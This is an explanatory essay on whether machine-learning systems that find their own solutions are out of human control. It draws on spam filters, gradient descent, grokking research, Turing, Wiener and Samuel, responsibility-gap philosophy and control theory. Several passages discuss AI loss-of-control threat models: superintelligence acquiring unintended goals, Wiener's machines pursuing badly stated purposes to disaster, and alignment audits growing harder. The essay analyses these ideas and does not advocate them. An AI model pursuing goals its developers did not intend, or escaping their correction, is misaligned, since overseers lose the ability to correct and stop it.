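# Are machine learning systems that find their own solutions inherently out of human control?

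## What does it mean that a learning system finds its own solution?

In machine learning, people make software by fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. They supply a goal, some data and a search procedure, and a computer adjusts a set of numbers until the program scores well on the goal. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence, from spam filters to chatbots, is made this way. Nobody writes the solution in advance, and in large systems nobody can fully interpret it afterwards. Some writers conclude that such systems are inherently out of human control, while others see them as ordinary statistics described in alarming terms. To judge between these views, it helps to know what people leave undecided when they train a system, which depends a good deal on what one means by "solution".

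### Writing a rule and learning one

Spam filtering is a good first case because people have done it both with hand-written rules and with learning systems. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes about six months spent writing software that looked for individual features of junk mail. One such rule, marking every message that contains the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the innocent mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent messages.

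Graham then took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones, and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. From these counts, the program gave every word a probability of indicating spam. A word that occurred 40 times in the spam and once in the ordinary mail would get 40/(40 + 2), or about 0.95. The 2 is there because Graham doubled the counts for ordinary mail to avoid flagging innocent messages. For each new message, the program combined the probabilities of the fifteen most telling words and called the message spam if the result was above 0.9. On Graham's own mail, the program missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no innocent messages.

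Anybody would have guessed many of the high-scoring words, but Graham had never thought of "ff0000", the code for bright red in web pages, which proved as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The program calculated the individual word scores from the mail, using choices Graham had made about which mail to count, the formula, the doubling and the cut-off. He also picked, by trial and error, a probability of 0.4 for words that had not appeared before.

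Some systems are only partly learned. In SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that Flach uses as an introductory example in *Machine Learning*, people wrote the tests, and a learning method sets how many points each test is worth. A message with 5 points or more goes to the junk folder. Flach once found an important message there, about a paper for a conference whose web address had eleven characters in a row without a vowel. Two tests for vowel-less addresses had given it 2.5 and 3.1 points. People had written both tests, presumably without that conference in mind. Hand-written rules can therefore surprise the people who wrote them too, so a surprising result isn't always due to learning.

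### What people choose and what the search sets

In a typical training run, people choose the data, the objective, the architecture and the search procedure. The objective is the score that training pushes up or down. The architecture is the form of the calculation, with blanks where numbers will go, and the search procedure fills in those blanks. The numbers are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. A neural network, the kind of architecture behind most current systems, starts with random or near-random parameters. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that the network can do nothing useful at that stage.

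The human choices constrain the result more than the phrase "finds its own solution" suggests. Jesse Dunietz's *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (Nautilus, 2016) illustrates this with a puzzle that pairs 1 and 4 with 5, 2 and 5 with 12, and 3 and 6 with 21, then asks for the result for 8 and 11. One pattern multiplies the first number by one more than the second, which gives 96. Another adds both numbers to the previous line's result, which gives 40. A program that has no access to the previous line cannot arrive at 40, and the engineer decides whether it has that access.

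Graham's program got its numbers by counting. Most current systems get theirs by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the program's output is on one example. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, writes learning as the search for parameters θ that make the average loss over N training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/N) × [loss(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + loss(x_N, y_N; θ)]

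Here each x is an input and each y is the right answer for it. Cho explains that the obvious loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, works badly because a tiny change to the parameters almost never changes an answer. The loss stays flat, so it gives no information about which way to adjust the parameters. Engineers therefore train on a smoother loss, which means that even in this simple setting, the score the computer minimises differs somewhat from what people want.

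The usual search procedure is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly (the gradient, or slope), and moves the parameters the other way:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope

Take the smallest possible model, y = wx, with one parameter w and one training example, x = 2 and y = 6. Start at w = 1. The model predicts 2, misses by 4, and has a squared error of 16. The squared error is (2w − 6)², whose slope with respect to w is 4(2w − 6), or −16 at this point. The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1 the new value is

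w = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

The prediction is now 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. A second step gives w = 2.92, and further steps approach 3. The training procedure calculated these values of w, but a person chose the step size. With a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the first step would have overshot to w = 5.8, the squared error would have risen to 31.36, and later steps would have overshot by even more. Training a large network repeats this arithmetic for billions of parameters at once, usually with a small batch of examples for each step.

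Sometimes there are no right answers to compare the system's outputs with. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions, receives a reward, which is a score for what those actions lead to, and is trained to increase the total reward. Whatever the objective, people mostly care about generalisation, which is how the model behaves on cases outside its training data. Statistical theory offers some guarantees about generalisation under certain conditions.

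### Parameters

In the plainest sense, the system's own solution is its list of parameters. People chose the conditions, and the search set the values, which also depend to some extent on random starting numbers. Often more than one list satisfies the conditions. Flach's textbook describes a toy spam filter with two tests and four messages, where only the spam triggers both tests. If the tests carry equal weights, any weight between 2.5 and 5 sorts all four messages correctly. The training data provide no basis for choosing one value in that range over another, which researchers call underspecification.

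Anyone with the model's file can look up the value of every parameter. In the model y = wx, that value fully explains what the model does, because a w of 3 means "multiply by three". But a person can't tell what procedure a billion parameters carry out just by reading their values, so the procedure has to be considered separately.

### The procedure that the parameters carry out

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows what a learned procedure can look like. The researchers trained a transformer, the same architecture as today's language models but much smaller, to add whole numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where the count starts again from 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network received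 each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

At first the network only memorised, and it was soon perfect on the training pairs and poor on all the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. The researchers then examined the network's internals to see what it was computing.

They found that it was adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with an ordinary clock, on which a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. The hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and three hours add 90°. The sum, 390°, is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. On a clock with 113 positions, the spacing is about 3.19°, so 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37.

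The network does this with coordinates. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next, and it combines two numbers by identities familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. A single circle with the numbers in their normal order would barely separate the correct answer, which scores 1, from its neighbours, which score 0.998, the cosine of 3.19°. The network instead uses five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. The five scores add up to a clear peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

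The researchers' deletion tests make it unlikely that they were reading trigonometry into the network's numbers. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else improved performance, lowering the loss by 70%.

Nobody asked for rotations or built them in, but the researchers' settings still mattered. They had switched on weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters, and without this or some comparable pressure their networks never got past memorising. Chance affected which frequencies the rotations used. Other random starting values also led to rotations, but one run used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another used 40, 44 and 53. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, later proved for a simpler two-layer network that the starting values determine which frequency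 comes to dominate in each unit.

A modest change in design can lead a network to learn a different procedure from the same data, one that passes the same test but has different weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues, working modulo 59, replaced the transformer's attention mechanism (the part that controls how information moves between inputs) with a constant. The altered network averaged the two points on the circle and read the answer from the slice containing the midpoint, so they named the procedure "Pizza". Unlike adding angles, this procedure fails when the two points are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre, where the slices meet and the midpoint doesn't indicate which answer is right. The network compensated by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with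 three.

How different the two procedures are depends on how they are described. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which would make the outcome less haphazard than it first looked. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier studies had not fully explained why training arrives at circles in the first place. The paper looks for the explanation in the statistics of the training data.

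Modular addition is a toy problem, and Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models contain many more such mechanisms. Still, the general situation is the same in larger models. Trott writes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that engineers set the data, the starting parameters, the objective and the architecture of a language model but typically do not control the mechanisms that form inside it. They know the values of the parameters and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. They mostly lack an account of which parts produce which behaviour, and researchers who study models' internals are still working on one. Trott has mixed feelings about the slogan that such models are "grown, not made", because it conveys that something is missing from our understanding but not what.

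The modular addition network added correctly, as its makers wanted, though they had not specified how it should add. So even if an unspecified procedure affects human control, its results can still be good.

### The plan an agent makes while running

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions to finish a task, for instance with software tools. Given a bug to fix, a coding agent may search the files, run the tests, edit a function, run the tests again and then try something else. This sequence results from the model's parameters, the user's request and what the tools return during the run, and it did not exist beforehand in anyone's code or as an entry among the parameters. AI Engineer, which organised a 2025 conference on AI coding, reported from a talk on training one such agent that one attempt may finish quickly while another makes a long series of tool calls or installs a package.

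The developer chose the tools, the permissions and the reward used in training, and the user chose the task. Training had already set the parameters, but the model worked out the particular steps only during the run. A plan is easier to inspect than a procedure stored in the parameters because it usually leaves a log of commands that a person can read, though the log does not show why the model took each step. But because plans form during the run, a developer can test a model's parameters for weeks before release and still see only a sample of the plans they might lead to.

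### What changes after training stops

Some learning systems are meant to keep learning while in use, but most language-model agents are not. Graham wanted his filter to have a second delete button for spam, so that each user's deletions would update the counts. Developers usually deploy language-model agents with fixed parameters because, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains, continual updates are costly and complicated. A conversation with such a model affects the rest of that conversation but doesn't change the parameters.

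A model's behaviour can change even when its parameters are fixed, because its inputs can change. Memory is one source of new inputs. The Memory Company, which has an obvious interest in the result, reported in *Learning on the Job* (2026) that success rates rose when a model with fixed parameters could look up written rules drawn from its earlier attempts, while the same model without the memory did not improve. What the system learned is stored as sentences in ordinary language. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, counts this as an advantage, since an operator can correct or delete an item of memory without retraining anything. Tools also change the inputs, by bringing in web pages, files and test results that nobody saw at training time, and they let the model's output have effects in the world.

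Retraining changes the parameters, and some companies now retrain quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' reactions to its coding agent Composer into rewards for further training, often collecting them within an hour of a suggested edit. It releases a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's account. For a separate model that suggests edits as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next, which it considered fast for the industry. Each version's parameters still stay fixed while it runs, and the model learns between versions, under a reward that people wrote and can change. But a company that releases versions this often has at most a few hours to test each one before the next replaces it.

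## Who has called this a loss of control, and what is the argument?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was discussing whether a machine could originate anything, not whether people could control it. But her remark can sound reassuring, because a machine that does only what its makers order would seem to be under their control. Much of the argument about learning machines began with disputes over whether her remark applies to them.

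### Turing's teacher

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. He estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years. He proposed instead to write a much simpler "child machine" and teach it, partly by rewards and punishments. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and expected a very large number of solutions to do so. This idea is close to what researchers now call underspecification.

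Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he said programmers try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He thought they managed this only with a struggle, since most of the programs one could write would make a machine do things that nobody could make sense of.

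Turing's best example of an unpredictable machine involved no learning. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He had written every instruction himself, yet he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a new number. Knowing a program's instructions doesn't make their results obvious either. Turing called it a fallacy to assume that people see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it.

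He also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine can change its rules by learning even though rules completely describe how it will behave. He answered that some rules stay fixed while others change under them, and compared this to the Constitution of the United States. Similarly, a neural network's training procedure stays fixed while its parameters change. Whether people dictated the result depends partly on whether one means the procedure or the parameters, and this ambiguity recurs throughout the exchange that followed ten years later.

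Turing thought that a teacher could manage by partly predicting the machine's behavior, as people who teach children already do. He did not conclude from the teacher's ignorance that the machine would be out of control.

### Wiener and Samuel on a draughts program

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play draughts (checkers) well enough to beat him. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought such programs refuted the idea that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. Wiener (1960) explained how they worked in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to features of a position, such as the value of the pieces and how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest total.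 A learning program also stops from time to time to calculate from its past games which weights would have best matched the games it won, then uses those weights when it resumes play.

After 10 to 20 hours of this, the draughts programs could clearly outplay their programmers, although they were still clumsy in the endgame. Wiener concluded that the programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

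The word "completely" matters a lot to this claim. Samuel could not foresee his program's moves or the weights it would learn, but he had chosen the features it weighed and could change them or switch the program off. It also played good draughts, as he wanted. A machine can beat a person at a game while remaining under control in these ways, so the defeat is weak evidence of a loss of control.

Wiener had a better argument, which was about time. He accepted that people may, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build. But they may understand it only after it has finished its work, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles work but give them no sense of their body's position, so they cannot stand. Someone with a working off-switch can be equally helpless if they don't know when to use it.

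In two of Wiener's examples, the machinery is also given a badly chosen goal. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that has learned strategy from war games wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener therefore advised people who use machines they cannot interrupt to check first whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

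The bottle factory doesn't learn. It carries out a fixed instruction, and the owner finds out too late that the instruction was a bad one. Wiener thought learning makes this kind of failure more likely because the designer no longer understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and so is less able to see trouble coming. On this account, people lose control through some combination of speed, poor information and a badly stated purpose, and they can do something about all three. In a later interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he similarly said that computers might get the upper hand "if we don't take a realistic attitude", and blamed the danger mainly on intellectual laziness.

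He did make one broader claim. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But this would apply to any intelligent machine, equally to one that somebody had written by hand.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from occasional malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

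A lot depends on what "subsidiary" covers. The draughts program's final weights followed from Samuel's rules and the games it had played, so in that sense he had put them in. But he had not thought of them and could not have written them down beforehand. If he could have, he would not have needed a program that learned. Similarly, the mail Graham supplied to his spam filter contained "ff0000", but it had never occurred to him as a sign of spam. Samuel's point about the will also does not address the bottle factory, which has no will and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked.

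Two decades later, in comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. But he agreed with Wiener's earlier view that the dangers of computers are those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. By then the two men were not so far apart on the facts, since both could say that the factory owner gave a foolish order. They differed over whether to call what followed a danger of the machine or a mistake by its owner.

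A passage in Creative Computing (1977) combines parts of both positions. If a computer thinks, learns and creates, it does so because of its program, as Samuel held. But this doesn't mean that the programmer can accurately predict what the program will do, or that the program can be no more intelligent than the programmer.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

If a learning machine harms someone in a way nobody could have predicted, it is hard to say who is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can be held responsible. The argument is probably the most careful attempt to show that learning leads to a lack of control, and it goes roughly as follows.

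People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which for Matthias means that they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely, and had suitable alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes how the machine will behave. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If you burn your house down with a candle that is working normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

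Sometimes neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine has control over it. Matthias imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. He thought learning machines would make such cases common. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so no manual can describe in advance what it will do. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour, so neither has enough control to be responsible. He did not think society could realistically give up such machines, so he expected this gap in responsibility to keep widening.

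Some of Matthias's examples support his conclusion better than others. In one, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, but Matthias noted that it might be possible to prove that the lift's algorithm will eventually minimise the total waiting time in the building. If so, the manufacturer has considerable control over the lift's overall performance, though very little over any single journey.

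Another example is a system that looks for lung cancer cells, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but more likely to raise false alarms. Patients who get false alarms may suffer badly, but the designers deliberately chose which kind of error would be more common, so it seems odd to say they lacked control over the errors.

The most convincing example is imaginary. A robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then it runs into a child. Nobody told it to gallop, and the manufacturer may never have considered that it could.

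Matthias gave two technical reasons for thinking that such problems are built into the technology. First, he argued that a system learning by trial and error while in use will inevitably make errors. That is right, but most language-model agents run with fixed parameters, so their developers can at least test the same parameters that customers will use. Second, he argued that nobody can inspect the information stored in a neural network, whereas people can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system. This was reasonable in 2004 but is too strong now that researchers have worked out the procedure in the modular addition network, although large models are still mostly opaque.

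### What the critics dispute

The article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that the leading theories can assign to people and the responsibility that, intuitively, somebody should bear. A lack of control therefore produces a gap only if somebody should be responsible for the harm, which may not be the case when, for example, an executive misses a meeting.

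In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that a military commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, which the argument for a responsibility gap relies on. Himmelreich argues that being in command can make people responsible for what happens under them. A commander who can order an attack or call it off has considerable influence over whether people are harmed, even if the weapon determines the details.

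Other critics focus more on responsibility. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies, so they open no gap. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Königs (2022) asks believers in the gap to say more precisely when it occurs and why it would be bad. The second request is fair, since Matthias himself mentioned that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) keep the idea but divide it into at least four problems, concerning blame, moral accountability, public accountability, and people's active duty to prevent harm. They trace these to organisations and laws as well as to technology.

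Of these replies, only Himmelreich's bears much on whether people control learning machines. The others could be entirely right about responsibility even if nobody had any control, just as an insurer can be liable for storm damage. Also, showing that nobody controlled a particular event does not show that nobody controlled the machine.

### Choosing to deploy an unpredictable machine

An obvious objection to Matthias is that somebody decided to install the lift, and by his own conditions this decision looks like a controlled act. The building's owner knows that the lift learns and will sometimes behave strangely, is free to decide, and can usually buy an ordinary lift instead. Matthias anticipated the objection in a footnote. He granted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but called this "a different point" and added that there might have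 been no safe alternative.

The owner's choice about how often long waits happen matters more to whether people control the lift than to who caused one particular wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adaptive lifts strand somebody for half an hour once in every 100,000 journeys, and that a building has 2,000 journeys a day. That is one incident every 50 days, or about seven a year. The owner can't say who will be stuck or when, but decides whether the building has about seven of these incidents a year or none, and can change that decision later.

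This works only if somebody has a reasonable idea of what can go wrong and how often. The manufacturer of the robot dog may not know how fast the dog will learn to run or how many children it will hit, but anyone can foresee that a robot moving around a home by itself might run into a child. That is enough to justify a speed limit or some padding. People can often guard against a harm without predicting the exact behaviour. If they can foresee neither the behaviour nor the kind of harm, deploying the system is more like placing a bet, because they can choose how much to risk but can't control the result.

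The decision also has to be reversible. If a machine acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, as in Wiener's examples, the person who starts it may have no further control over what it does. And Matthias was right that alternatives matter. A rural clinic without a pathologist has to choose between an imperfect machine and no diagnosis, which is a real choice but a poor one. So the decision to deploy an unpredictable machine gives people some control over it. How much depends on what they know about the risks and whether they can withdraw the machine.

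### "Grown, not built"

In current debates about AI, people usually make the claim through a metaphor, saying that AI systems are grown rather than built. Those who use this metaphor broadly agree about how training works but draw quite different conclusions from it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the metaphor of growth in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* and credited it to his colleague Chris Olah. He wrote that developers set the conditions for growth, but that the exact structure that emerges is unpredictable and hard to explain. He inferred from this that developers cannot confidently rule out dangerous behaviour they have not yet seen, and that researchers need to learn to read models' internals before the models become extremely powerful. He thought researchers had a realistic chance of doing so.

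Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew a much darker conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They argue that training an AI to behave well does not determine what it will end up wanting, and that nobody will be able to correct an AI much more intelligent than people. The metaphor of "growing" models is only the start of this argument, which also depends on claims about how AI systems acquire goals and what a superhuman one could do. Someone could accept that developers "grow" models and still reject both of those claims.

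*Grown, Not Crafted*, a summary of the idea in the You On AI Field Guide, describes the opacity of such systems as a structural fact that better tools will not remove. The modular addition network is a counterexample, at least for small models. The summary's point about correction is stronger. When a model misbehaves, developers usually train it further until the behaviour becomes less likely in situations like those in training. They may never find the cause, so the behaviour can return in a new situation. A programmer who finds and removes a faulty line of code has better reason to think the problem is gone.

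Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, gave a modest version of the claim in September 2026. Mallen told VandeHei and Allen (2026), for their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than they are with traditional software, and that "you're sort of growing it". Mallen's quoted words do not mention control. The reporters add that claim themselves, writing that the people making AI "admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". A column in IT Brief Australia makes a similar jump, from the statement that "we cannot dictate precisely what will grow" to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how people can keep control of AI systems as they become more capable.

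In the December post *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, Ruby (2026) offers the most favorable version of the comparison. Ruby defines technology as anything people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves. An engineer could explain why each part of a car is there. Ruby instead groups AI with wheat and horses, as something people shaped without designing each part.

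The comparison doesn't by itself suggest that AI is out of control. As Trott points out, "grow" is also something that people do, as when a farmer grows wheat. A gardener chooses the soil, seeds, water and light without directly controlling how the plant develops. Farmers got reliable harvests for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, and riders manage horses without being able to dictate every step. Horses sometimes bolt, so people also use reins and fences. But farmers and riders had many generations to learn how their slowly changing species behaved. AI developers release new models every few months, and some companies update theirs within hours, so they have much less experience with each one.

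The comparisons to wheat and horses leave out that training can produce unexpected abilities. A farmer who plants wheat may get a bad harvest, but knows that it will be wheat. Trott also gives an analogy in which engineers adjust a machine of cogs and levers until it gives off the right pattern of exhaust fumes, and are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. They know what they trained it to do and can see every cog, but they can't fully explain why it drives or which cogs make it go forward or back. Similarly, developers first train language models to predict the next word, and then find that the models can do many other things.

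### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning that these writers share or criticise runs like this:

1. People did not dictate the solution. They set the conditions, and the search settled the rest.
2. So people cannot predict everything that the system will do.
3. Nor do they fully understand how it does what it does.
4. People control a system only if they can predict or understand what it will do.
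5. So people do not control the system.

The opening claim is true of any learned model, but it does not imply that the model is unpredictable. Gradient descent found that w should be 3 in the model y = wx, and anyone can now predict every answer that model will give. Conversely, a person wrote all of Turing's Manchester program, and observers still could not predict it. The modular addition network shows that people can also understand a solution nobody wrote. People cannot fully predict or understand large models, but that is a finding about those models. It does not follow from the fact that they learned, and it would have to be checked again for other models.

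The most problematic premise is the one linking control to prediction or understanding, which writers often leave unstated. If it means that people must be able to predict everything a system does, then nobody controls a horse, a car on an icy road or a large company, and the conclusion is not very interesting. The premise is much more plausible if people only need to predict enough for the purpose at hand, but then the conclusion no longer follows from the earlier steps, because people who can't predict everything may still predict enough. To find out whether they can, somebody would have to look at the particular system and what people use it for. Some theories of control also treat prediction as less important than being able to correct the system as it goes along.

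The argument has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a system that learns cannot be controlled, which would mean that Graham's spam filter was out of his control. The weak version is only that control is not automatic. People who write a program by hand have some reason to expect it to do what they wrote, although they are often wrong. People who train a model have less reason to expect this, so they have to establish control by other means, such as testing the model, inspecting it, limiting what it can do, or making sure they can stop it.

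Matthias comes closest to the strong version, because he says that the makers of learning machines cannot predict them even in principle. Yet he also writes of a "partial loss" of the operator's control, and he sets out to prove the narrower claim that nobody has enough control to be held responsible. Most of Wiener's article is about the conditions under which people fail to intervene in time, which fits the weak version, although his sentence about the draughts programs sounds like the strong one. Samuel rejected the strong version outright. Turing accepted that the teacher would not know what was happening inside the machine, but drew neither conclusion from this.

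Among the recent writers, Amodei holds the weak version. Evan Hubinger seems to hold it too. He leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing the alignment of its models, meaning whether they keep to the goals their developers intend. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that auditing models for this "is starting to get really hard" and that researchers will need new techniques to keep up. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the most extreme conclusion here, but it is about superintelligence made with present methods and understanding, and they do not claim that every system that learns is beyond control. They disagree with Amodei largely about whether people can find a way to control much more powerful systems before somebody builds one.

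## What does it take to be in control of something?

The argument that a learned model is out of control because nobody can fully predict or understand it depends on what control requires. Engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several answers, and some require far more prediction and understanding than others.

### Steering a system and seeing its state

Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, describes a system by its state, a list of numbers that captures everything about its present that matters for its future. People steer the system by choosing inputs. Engineers call a system controllable if the right inputs could take it from any state to any other in a finite time.

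Consider a heated room whose state is two temperatures, indoors and outdoors, and suppose that they change from hour to hour like this:

indoors next hour = 0.8 × indoors + 0.2 × outdoors + heating

outdoors next hour = outdoors

A heater obviously can't change the weather, but the calculation that proves it also works for systems where the answer is less obvious. Engineers write this kind of system as

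next x = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state, u is the input, A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the immediate effect of the input. By a rule named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, a system with n variables is controllable exactly when the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. The room has two variables, so only B and AB matter. B is (1, 0), because one degree of heating adds one degree indoors and nothing outdoors. AB is (0.8, 0), which is what remains of that degree an hour later. Both point in the indoor direction, so the rank is 1 instead of 2, and no amount of heating will steer the outdoor temperature.

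Now replace the outdoors with a thick stone wall that the room slowly warms:

wall next hour = 0.1 × indoors + 0.9 × wall

AB becomes (0.8, 0.1), which points in a different direction from B, so the rank is 2. If it were powerful enough, a heater that can also cool could bring the room and the wall to any pair of temperatures within two hours, even though it affects the wall only through the room.

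A related idea is observability. A system is observable if people can work out its state from what they measure. Suppose the thermometer in the first room reads 20° and then, after an hour without heating, 18°. It must be 10° outdoors, because 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18. The owner can therefore work out the outdoor temperature but can't change it. This is unlikely to bother the owner, since two degrees of heating an hour will keep the room at 20°. An "uncontrollable" system can be satisfactory if nobody needs to control the part that is beyond their influence.

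*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to models that generate text and images. It treats a conversation as the system and the user's prompts as the inputs, and measures a property of the output, such as its length or the number of cars in a picture. A model is controllable for that property if users can get every value in some range, whatever the opening prompt was. The paper estimates controllability by sampling, because nobody can derive it from a model's billions of parameters.

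If an outcome comes up with probability p, then m random trials will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing any that is at least this common is no more than N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ, the researchers need at least N trials, and

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

If there are ten possible outcomes, 51 trials are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every outcome that comes up at least one time in ten. Finding those that come up one time in a hundred takes 528 trials, and one time in a million about 5.3 million. The method requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it can't rule out that an unusual prompt nobody sampled would lead to an outcome the trials missed.

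Cheng and colleagues found that the models they tested were rarely controllable, even on simple tasks, and that results varied a lot between models and tasks. They asked only which outputs people can reach, not how to find a prompt that reaches them. The same distinction matters for training. Anyone with a model's file can overwrite its parameters with any numbers they like, so the parameters are completely controllable in Kálmán's sense. But nobody knows which numbers would produce exactly the behaviour they want.

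Observability has a similar limitation. A developer can read every number inside a running model without knowing what the numbers mean, and users see much less. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that language models are generally observable from their outputs, except when the provider puts a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. With a system prompt, different hidden states can produce the same visible text, and the provider can sometimes steer those states without the user knowing. The experiments used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are now old models.

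### Feedback and the range of responses

A fixed plan is a poor way to heat a room when the weather changes. Suppose the owner works out the two degrees of heating needed an hour and leaves the heater at that setting. If the outdoor temperature then falls from 10° to 0°, the room cools to 18° after one hour and 16.4° after two, and eventually falls to 10°. A thermostat does much better because it measures the temperature, compares it with the target and turns up the heat when the room is too cold. It works without a weather forecast or an explanation of why the room got colder. This method is called feedback, and Wiener put it at the centre of cybernetics.

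Feedback reduces the need for prediction but doesn't remove it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. A thermostat's model is little more than "heating makes the room warmer", but the thermostat depends on it. If somebody connected the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, feedback would make a cold room colder. Control requires a roughly correct prediction of what a correction will do, including when developers correct a machine learning system by training it further.

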